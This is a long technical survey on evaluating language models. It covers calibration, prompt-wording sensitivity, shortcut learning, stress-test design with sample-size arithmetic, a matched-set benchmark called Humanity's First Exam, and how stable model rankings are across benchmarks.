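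Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used this link to improve confidence estimates. A tester can estimate a model's uncertainty by asking a question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

Repeating one wording captures only the first term, so it underestimates the uncertainty of a wording-sensitive model. Cox and colleagues compared six runs of one wording with one run of each of six paraphrases. The paraphrases gave better uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. They call this an improvement in calibration, but they used AUROC, which measures discrimination.

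Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose a much broader unification, in which hallucination, stereotyped writing and needless refusals are all forms of miscalibration. They compare the distribution of outputs a model produces with the distribution it should match. This notion of calibration is wider than agreement between confidence and accuracy. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, for example, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time instead of 10%. Hu and colleagues describe their framework as diagnostic rather than causal, so it provides a common way to measure these failures but doesn't show that they have a common origin.

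### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Evidence that calibration fails when inputs change predates the current generation of models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first large, rigorous comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that calibration got worse under shift even where accuracy partly held up. Later work found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve both calibration and accuracy.

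Recent studies of language models also found calibration errors on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested models trained on human preferences. On unfamiliar data, their medium- and high-confidence answers were right far less often than that confidence implied, and temperature scaling corrected only part of the gap. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to estimate their confidence. On science and trivia questions, these models were still better calibrated than most alternatives, but clear calibration errors remained.

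Methods that correct a model's confidence can also learn something like a shortcut. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested one method that worked well on data similar to what it was fitted on. When the researchers fitted it on one kind of mathematics problem and applied it to another, it did worse than the model's unadjusted token probabilities. It had apparently learned a relationship that held only in the data used to fit it. The paper's main method held up better. Under a change of language, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

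Shortcuts that fail would produce these results, but so would harder questions. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Unfamiliar inputs are often harder, and a model whose confidence falls by less than its accuracy will look overconfident on them even if it never used a shortcut. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing conflict cases with equally hard cases in which the cue still points to the correct answer.

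### Do the failures occur in the same models?

If one cause explained all three failures, models that improved on one should also improve on the others. Rabanser and colleagues measured two of the three, wording and confidence, in the same 15 models, so we can test this for those two. They ran the models as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

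Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent agents could therefore estimate their overall success rate on GAIA better than older agents could, but they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail. Robustness to paraphrase improved only modestly. Most leading agents lost little accuracy when the researchers reworded τ-bench tasks, which allow only a narrow set of actions, but several lost a lot on GAIA.

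These different rates of progress are evidence against a single cause, but the failures could still be partly linked. The τ-bench results are also imprecise. With 26 tasks, the standard error for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time can be as high as 9 percentage points.

Differences in accuracy can make the failures look more closely related than they are. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent, and is also calibrated if it is always certain. As models approach that limit, flips and calibration errors must both shrink. The two could therefore be correlated across a mix of weak and strong models even if nothing else connected them, so comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative.

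Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, make such a comparison possible. They tested open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with five versions of every prompt. On two benchmarks that ask the model to label a short text, one version put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and the request for an answer after it. This version lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main analysis, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, where guessing would give 25%.

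On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6.3 points, up or down. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a longer question makes the task clear by itself. However, their standard prompt for reasoning questions also opened with an instruction, so the change to the prompt may have been smaller there.

The models had similarly low accuracy on MMLU-Pro, one of the reasoning benchmarks. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. The spread in this table is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four versions of the prompt:

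| Model | Accuracy | Spread | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 1.4 points | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 6.4 points | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 10.6 points | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 15.6 points | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 18.8 points | 0.315 | 0.673 |

Models with a larger spread tended to have worse-calibrated token probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.8. For stated confidence, the correlation was only 0.1. Mistral-7B was the most stable model, but its stated confidence was the second-worst calibrated. Five models are too few to establish either result, since a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Still, the link between wording sensitivity and poor calibration may depend on which kind of confidence a researcher measures.

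The failures can also be linked across questions within a single model. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had models extract information from medical records and reworded the instructions. Models tended to be more confident in the answers that stayed the same, but confidence did not fully predict which answers would change. Some models that looked well calibrated still changed their answers when the wording changed. Each task had only 100 or 200 examples, so these results are fairly rough.

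Model size is one possible common cause, because larger models tend to be more accurate. In Rabanser and colleagues' results, calibration and robustness generally improved with size, while consistency over repeated runs often got worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared size with spread in ten models and found correlations from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. A positive value means larger models were less stable. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with so few models, only one above about 0.65 would have been.

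One of the ten models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a spread of 91.6 points on a sentiment benchmark. The researchers allowed 32 tokens for an answer, which may have cut the model off, because it was trained to reason before answering. Without this model, the correlation on that benchmark would fall from 0.26 to about 0.1.

Other studies also give conflicting results on how model size affects prompt sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that larger ones were less sensitive, although their measure tracks changes inside the model that may not alter its answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites older results for Llama-2-chat, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 15.6 at 70 billion.

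### How measurement can link the failures

A model's stated confidence is also an answer to a question, so it too can change with the question's wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for stated confidence of 0.986 when researchers reworded the request for an answer, and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The prompt can also affect whether a reply contains a readable confidence value. With one version of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment benchmark contained a number that Karmakar and Chatterjee's program could read, compared with at least 94% for the three other versions. Averaging over the prompts would have left out most of one version's results without showing that they were missing.

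A faulty scorer can make two failures appear together. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy seemed to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. They traced most of the drop to their own scorer, which accepted an answer only if the correct letter stood at the start of the reply or of its last line. The models usually put the letter inside a sentence. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%. Under the original scorer, a confident correct answer could count both as a flip and as a confident mistake, so this one rule would make a model look both sensitive to wording and overconfident.

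An error in the answer key, by contrast, applies to every wording of a task, so it makes a model look overconfident without necessarily adding flips. Of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, 24 contained errors. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks and found that removing them improved calibration for nearly every agent but did not reliably improve robustness.

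### Does repairing one failure repair another?

Correlations can't show what would happen if developers repaired one failure. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried such a repair on guard models, which score the safety of another model's responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41.

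The researchers had a language model write paraphrases of each response and combined the guard's scores for them into one target, p̂. They then fine-tuned the guard to reduce the average distance from that target:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ | pᵢ − p̂ |

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i. This training uses no human labels. Pinneri and Louizos measured calibration on a separate benchmark that does have them. The flip rate in the table is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict, averaged over three ranges of the original score:

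| Guard model | ECE before | ECE after | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.185 | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.183 | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.423 | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.089 | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.127 | 27.9% | 9.1% |

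Pinneri and Louizos see this as evidence of a fundamental connection between consistency and calibration, but greater consistency doesn't always bring better calibration. Calibration improved in four of the six guards, but it got worse in both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated, even though their flip rates fell.

The choice of target seems to matter more than consistency. When the target was the plain average of the paraphrases' scores, flip rates usually fell furthest, but the average ECE of the six guards stayed at 0.273. The results in the table come from a target that is often below the middle of the scores, which makes the guard more cautious. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lowering scores that were too high rather than from bringing scores closer together.

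The fall in flip rates may also not hold across all responses. Flips became less common in all six models among responses that a guard originally scored below 0.5, but more common in five of the six among responses it scored at 0.5 or above. The reported rates suggest that most responses were in the second group, so the total number of flips may have risen.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. One pair was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", and training a guard to score them alike could teach it to ignore a real difference.

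The result is much clearer for the reverse repair, temperature scaling, which changes a model's confidence but not its answers. With the line between safe and unsafe fixed at 0.5, it can't change any of a guard's verdicts, so it can't create or remove a flip. It lowered LLaMA Guard 1B's ECE from 0.287 to 0.181 with every verdict unchanged. ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate for scores near the middle fell from 50% to 3% only because scaling moved other responses into that range.

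Developers can therefore repair calibration without affecting wording sensitivity, while training for consistency can make calibration better or worse. Using both repairs gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards, which suggests they correct partly different errors. The experiment didn't test for shortcuts, so a guard that scores paraphrases alike may have stopped relying on superficial cues, or it may now rely on cues the paraphrases share.

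## Why construct stress tests instead of drawing a larger random sample?

A larger random sample may not expose the shortcuts, wording sensitivity and poor calibration that an accuracy score can hide. Rare inputs still make up about the same small share of the sample, and it can't reveal the effect of something the test never varies. A tester who suspects a particular failure can often find it with a few hundred inputs written to test for it.

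### How many random questions does a rare failure take?

Suppose 1% of the questions in a benchmark's source are conflict cases, as in the cow and camel example. Two models each answer 90% of the other questions correctly. One also gets 90% of the conflict cases right, while the other relies on the shortcut and gets them all wrong. Their expected accuracies are 90.0% and 89.1%.

The 0.9-point gap is well within the 1.9-point margin of error for a score of 90% on 1,000 questions. Giving both models the same questions helps only if they answer almost identically on the other questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the gap is still about 1.9 points. Even copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed disagreed on about 7% of held-out questions, and that much disagreement could easily hide a gap of this size.

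The number of questions needed to detect a gap g is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / g²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. The constants give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level. Here v is about 0.094 and g is 0.009, so the test needs about 9,000 questions. Even then, the tester would learn only that one model is slightly more accurate. A model that used no shortcut but knew slightly less would produce the same gap.

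The tester has to score the conflict cases separately to detect the shortcut. A random test of 1,000 questions contains about ten of them. If a model fails all ten, the problem is obvious, but many models rely on a shortcut only some of the time. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 19 points with ten cases and 3.4 points with 300.

If conflict cases make up a share δ of the source, the tester has to draw about m/δ random questions to get m of them. With δ = 1%, getting 300 conflict cases takes about 30,000 questions, or 33,000 for a 95% chance of getting at least 300. With δ = 0.1%, it takes about 300,000. Someone also has to pick out the conflict cases. A tester who knows which shortcut to look for can write the 300 cases directly.

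### What a perfect result proves

If a model passes every case, the tester will want to know how often it could still fail. Let r be the model's true failure rate on independent cases of one kind. The chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good except for very small tests:

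| Cases passed without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

A model that passes all ten conflict cases in a random 1,000-question test could still fail about a quarter of such cases. To show that it fails at most 1% of them, the tester needs 300 cases with no failures. With one failure in 300, the tester can show only that the model fails at most about 1.6%.

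The bound assumes that the cases are independent, which is harder to achieve with written cases than with randomly sampled ones. If a tester makes 300 sentences by putting different names into one template, a model may pass or fail nearly all of them together, so the result is weak evidence about other sentences. The bound also applies only to the kind of case the tester wrote.

### What no sample size can reveal

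The formula m/δ is undefined when δ is zero. In the 3D-reasoning task where the correct option was always the middle one, no question from the source could distinguish a model that understood the objects from one that always chose the middle. D'Amour and colleagues connect underspecification to a lack of "positivity", the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of factors has some chance of appearing in the data. If the cue always matches the correct answer in the source, the tester has to construct questions where the two differ.

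Wording sensitivity causes the same difficulty even when users' wordings vary a great deal. Let aᵢ again be the chance that a model answers question i correctly in a randomly chosen wording. If the tester asks each question in one wording, the share of correct answers estimates the average of aᵢ. But the chance that two wordings give different results is

average of 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

which also depends on the average of aᵢ². One answer per question contains no information about that second average.

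The two models described earlier both have a mean accuracy of 50%. The first is always right on half of the questions, and the second is right on every question in half of its wordings. If a test asks each question in only one wording, and the tester doesn't know which questions the first model can answer, the models' results look alike whether the test has 1,000 questions or a million. Asking just ten questions in two wordings each would almost certainly distinguish them. The first model would never get one wording of a question right and the other wrong, while the second would have less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding this on all ten questions.

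To measure wording sensitivity, a test only has to include each question in more than one wording. The tester can still draw both the questions and their wordings at random, for example from a log of what users typed.

A random sample can measure calibration as long as the tester records each model's confidence. Scale Labs does this for Humanity's Last Exam, calculating accuracy and calibration error from the same answers. It ranks models by accuracy on its leaderboard but emphasizes in the notes that calibration error is an important metric. A benchmark that reports only accuracy can therefore add a calibration metric instead of a stress test. Testers need a stress test when they want to know whether confidence will still match accuracy on a different kind of input.

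### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use a framework in which developers state a requirement as an explicit contract and testers try to show that the model breaks it. Their three types of stress test check requirements beyond average performance on the original distribution:

| Type | Requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | The model performs similarly on every group of inputs | Split a test set by a chosen feature and score each part |
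| Shifted | Average performance holds up when inputs change in a specific way | Build a test set from a different distribution |
| Contrastive | A particular change to an input has the expected effect on the output | Compare outputs for different versions of the same input |

Stratified tests are the stress tests most like ordinary benchmarking, because they can use questions the tester already has. Researchers have split test sets by patients' skin type, by subpopulation, and by topic or difficulty. A group that makes up 1% of a 1,000-question test has only ten questions, which is too small a sample, so testers often have to collect more inputs from small groups.

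### HARMONY and the make-up of an average

A benchmark with many groups produces a long list of scores. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes summarizing them with HARMONY, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to measure how well the overall score represents performance across a benchmark's subdomains. The paper's example is a biology test dominated by one branch of the subject. A model that does well only on that branch could look competent in biology as a whole.

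Let wᵢ be the share of questions in subdomain i, uᵢ the model's accuracy on them, and μ its overall accuracy. Each of the k subdomains gets a weight that falls as its accuracy moves away from the overall accuracy:

Kᵢ = exp( −((uᵢ − μ) / b)² )

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −(1 / log k) × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The last line is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. The bandwidth b controls how quickly the weight falls. We set b to 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their median, or 0.02 if that is larger.

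The formula has some odd consequences. In each row of this table, a model has an overall accuracy of 80% on a benchmark with three subdomains:

| Shares of the benchmark | Accuracy by subdomain | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 80%, 80%, 80% | 1.00 |
| One third each | 78%, 80%, 82% | 0.98 |
| One third each | 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.58 |

The second and third rows get the same score because the bandwidth widens with the spread of the accuracies. The fourth row gets a low score because one subdomain dominates the benchmark, even though the model's accuracy is exactly 80% on all three. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to reflect the benchmark's balance as well as the model's performance, and to describe the shape of the variation rather than its size. A reader therefore still needs the accuracy for each subdomain to tell whether a model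 is weak in any of them.

The researchers calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. For each model, a clustering program formed the subdomains by grouping questions to which the model responded with similar probabilities. This method could group questions by difficulty instead of subject, but the researchers report that people could interpret the clusters. Fixed groups based on text similarity also gave similar results for the benchmarks.

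The researchers then deleted questions from overrepresented groups. Models' accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, but their accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often shifted significantly. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because it deleted more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY. The results still show that an overall score can depend on how many questions a benchmark includes from each subdomain.

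### Testing on a different source

A shifted test can apply a known transformation to existing inputs. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The pixelated images on which the 50 copies of ResNet-50 performed differently are a test of this kind. The correct labels stay the same, so testers don't need to relabel the inputs.

Researchers can also collect new inputs under different conditions. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, which breaks many of the usual associations between an object and its surroundings. Another option is to change the instrument that records the data, as with the unfamiliar camera in the study of diabetic eye disease. Some reporting standards for medical AI require an evaluation on data that differ from the training data.

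A genetic experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows what a stress test can add. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, usually with a linear formula. Some variants are so strongly correlated that any of them predicts the trait about equally well in the original population, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. Using data from the UK Biobank, a large health database, the researchers built 1,000 versions of a score for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the groups.

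All the versions performed similarly on held-out data from the mostly British population used for training. Their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The standard method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British data but no better on the other group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Testing on more British people would have given a more precise ranking of the 1,000 versions, but that ranking only weakly predicts which ones work elsewhere.

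A model that passes one shifted test may still be vulnerable to another. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple neural network whose first layer has random weights. Two networks with different random weights had indistinguishable error on ordinary data, but the researchers could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and barely affected the other's. The shift used in a test should therefore match a change that users are likely to encounter.

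### Matched sets and contrast sets

A shifted test compares averages, so gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. Contrastive tests avoid this by comparing a model's output on each input with its output on one or more altered versions of that input. Some alterations should leave the answer unchanged. In fairness research, for example, testers replace a reference to one social group with a reference to another and check whether the model's decision changes.

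Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, mostly use small changes that alter the correct answer. Suppose a reading test has the sentence "Mara left the keys with Tom before flying to Lisbon" and the question "Who had the keys while Mara was away?" The answer is Tom. If the tester changes "left the keys with" to "took the keys back from", the answer is no longer Tom. A model that picks whichever person the question doesn't mention would get the original right and the altered version wrong.

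Tests that preserve the correct answer and tests that change it catch different failures. A model that always gives the same answer passes every test of the first kind but fails on contrast sets, where the correct answer changes. A model that responds to any change may do well on contrast sets but fail when the answer should stay the same. Gardner and colleagues also count how often a model answers every example in a set correctly, which is stricter than average accuracy.

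### CheckList

CheckList, a testing method published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, organizes such tests in the way that programmers test software. The tester draws up a table. Its rows are abilities that the model should have, such as handling negation, recognizing names or following the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

| Test | Expected result | Example for a model that rates the sentiment of reviews |
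|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gives a known correct answer to a simple case | "The food was not good" is negative |
| Invariance | The output stays the same after an irrelevant change | Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" doesn't change the rating |
| Directional expectation | The output moves in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one | Adding "I will never come back" doesn't make the rating more positive |

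For each relevant cell, the tester writes cases and reports the share that the model fails. A model might have a low failure rate on vocabulary and a high one on negation. Developers can learn much more about what to fix from these separate rates than from one overall score.

Templates reduce the work of writing test cases. A template such as "I didn't [verb] the [noun] in [city]" produces 300 sentences from five verbs, six nouns and ten cities, although these sentences are far from independent. Invariance and directional tests check only how the output changes, so testers can run them on unlabelled text, including real messages from users. Without labels, though, an invariance test can't distinguish a consistently correct model from a consistently wrong one, so CheckList pairs it with simple cases whose answers are known.

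### Why matched pairs need fewer questions

Matched pairs also get more information from each question. Suppose a change to the input lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 85%, and a tester wants to detect the drop. If the tester uses one random set of questions in the original form and a separate random set in the changed form, some of the difference between the results will come from one set being harder than the other. Asking the same questions in both forms removes that source of variation.

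The sample-size formula from the start of this section shows how much this saves. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate sets, the variance is

v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

With matched pairs, it depends on the loss rate L and the gain rate G:

v = L + G − (L − G)²

Suppose 6% of all questions go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, which gives the same 5-point drop. The variance is 0.2175 for separate sets and 0.0675 for matched pairs. With separate sets, the tester needs about 680 questions in each, or 1,360 answers in total. With matched pairs, the model answers each question in both forms, so the tester needs only about 210 questions, or 420 answers, which is less than a third as many.

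Matched pairs help most when losses and gains cancel out. In the earlier example, 12 of 100 answers became wrong after rewording and 12 became right. Comparing accuracy on separate sets would never reveal this, however large the sets, because accuracy is 70% in both wordings. With matched pairs, 24% of the answers flip, so testing 11 pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. The tester would then need repeated runs to check that the answers weren't changing by chance.

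### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google released on 24 November 2026, tests leading models on matched sets. It requires a model to answer an easy question correctly every time, including in closely related versions. The researchers began with 500 pilot prompts drawn from social media posts about AI mistakes, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. They used these to identify 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and obeying a formatting rule.

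They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that had not appeared publicly. Each seed had to test one ability, so that a failure would point to a specific weakness. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

Finally, a seed was kept only if the five models tested got it wrong at least once in 20 tries, four per model. The researchers ran this check in May and June 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite. Because the check removed questions that all five models answered correctly every time, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

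The process produced 321 seeds. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the abilities. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family contains a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. At least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

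The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, the main measure of consistency. Faisal explains that this measure requires 16 correct answers, four to each prompt in a family, although the researchers collected six per prompt.

A tester with six answers to each prompt can estimate the score for four attempts using the method described earlier for worst-case accuracy with a fixed number of wordings. The chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is 1 if all six are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these chances for a family's four prompts gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct, so one wrong answer among the family's 24 lowers its score from 1 to 1/3. The model's score is the average over the 136 families. Kelly and colleagues build on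 an earlier metric for AI agents that uses this estimate for single tasks.

The published results confirm that the measure uses more than one attempt per prompt. If a model gets 96% of prompts right with one attempt at each, it can fail at most 16% of the families, even if every error falls in a different one, so its family score would be at least 84%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the top five, had a family score of 80.5%.

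The scores also show how the errors are distributed. If the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, were independent and equally likely on every prompt, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. Its actual family score was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. The model is therefore more dependable on most tasks than its single-try accuracy suggests, but it fails repeatedly on some tasks in the remaining families.

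The top five models are within about two points of each other on single-try accuracy, but their scores on the stricter family measure range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Every model solved some families only part of the time. The share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 points, depending on the model.

These comparisons have fairly wide margins of error because the 544 prompts come from 136 families, so their results aren't all independent. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times. For a score of 92.4% on 136 families, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 4.5 points. The 12-point difference between the best and worst of the top five is probably real, but differences of two or three points could easily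 be due to chance.

The exam can also be a stratified test. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text, so improving how the model reads images would probably raise the family score more than giving it more time to reason.

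## What do random samples do better, and how can stress tests mislead?

Humanity's First Exam can't show how often leading models fail on easy questions in general, but a random sample can estimate this kind of rate. Suppose a clinic draws 1,000 questions at random from the 50,000 that patients typed into its chat service last month, and a model answers 900 of them correctly. The clinic can estimate that the model would have failed on about 5,000 of the 50,000, give or take 930. It couldn't make this estimate from a set of written test cases alone, because the designer of the set decided how many cases of each kind to include.

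A random sample can also include kinds of input that nobody thought to test. By the rule of three, 1,000 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind that makes up 0.3% of use. A tester who writes stress tests for negation and paraphrase may never discover that the model misreads doses given in tablespoons. One example is too few to measure the failure rate, but someone who reads the wrong answers may notice it and write more like it.

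### Rankings that outlast the scores

Few benchmarks sample a population as well defined as the clinic's, so their defenders often argue differently. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one. But models often rank in the same order across datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

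The best evidence comes from image classification. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. On the main new set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. An easier version used only photographs that at least 70% of human raters had matched to the label. When models were scored on whether the right label was among their five best guesses, the top 13 lost only 0.5 to 1.0 points on this version, and none moved more than one place.

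The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the main drop to a statistical bias in that choice and estimated that about 3.6 points remained unexplained.

Hardt gives two more examples. Model rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

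John Miller and colleagues found an even more regular pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They compared many models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The results often lay close to a straight line of the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If a is positive, models on the line keep their order however far their scores fall. With a = 1 and b = −0.4, for example, scores of 95%, 90% and 80% become 89%, 81% and 67%.

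Miller and colleagues found the relation weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for detecting tumours in tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals. A model trained on very different data can also lie far from the line. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared a standard classifier trained on ImageNet with CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions on the web. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the standard classifier scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%.

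These results may seem to conflict with the finding that accuracy on MNLI hardly predicted accuracy on HANS. But that study compared copies of one model with almost equal scores, while *Accuracy on the Line* compared models across a wide range. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models. Among models whose original scores are only u times as spread out, the correlation falls to

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

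if the points scatter evenly around a straight line. A correlation of 0.95 across all models becomes 0.15 among models with a twentieth of the spread. A benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones reliably and still be of almost no help in choosing between two close competitors.

The same limit applies to the evidence on paraphrase. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models and found that scores fell significantly while rankings stayed relatively stable. But the models' average accuracy on the benchmarks ranged from 24% to 87%. Six models averaged about 24% and nearly matched one another on every benchmark, as they would if each always picked the same option. Paraphrasing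 is unlikely to lift such a model past one that scores 80%. The five best models were within four points of each other, so we can infer little about their order from the overall stability.

### Why language-model rankings are less stable

Hardt has reservations about extending the defence to current leaderboards. Quanta Magazine reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. One problem is that language-model leaderboards often combine many tasks into a single ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task votes, and notes that adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

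Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average position of 1.3 against 1.7. Then two weaker models, C and D, join:

| Model | Position on task 1 | Position on task 2 | Position on task 3 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
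| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

B now leads, although A's and B's answers have not changed. Averaging accuracies instead of positions avoids this problem, but it gives the most influence to the tasks where scores vary most.

Rankings can also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) reports that one model may beat another on the hard questions of a format-following benchmark and lose to it on the easy ones. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, while model B gets 88% and 55%. A ranks first only if more than about 68% of the questions are easy.

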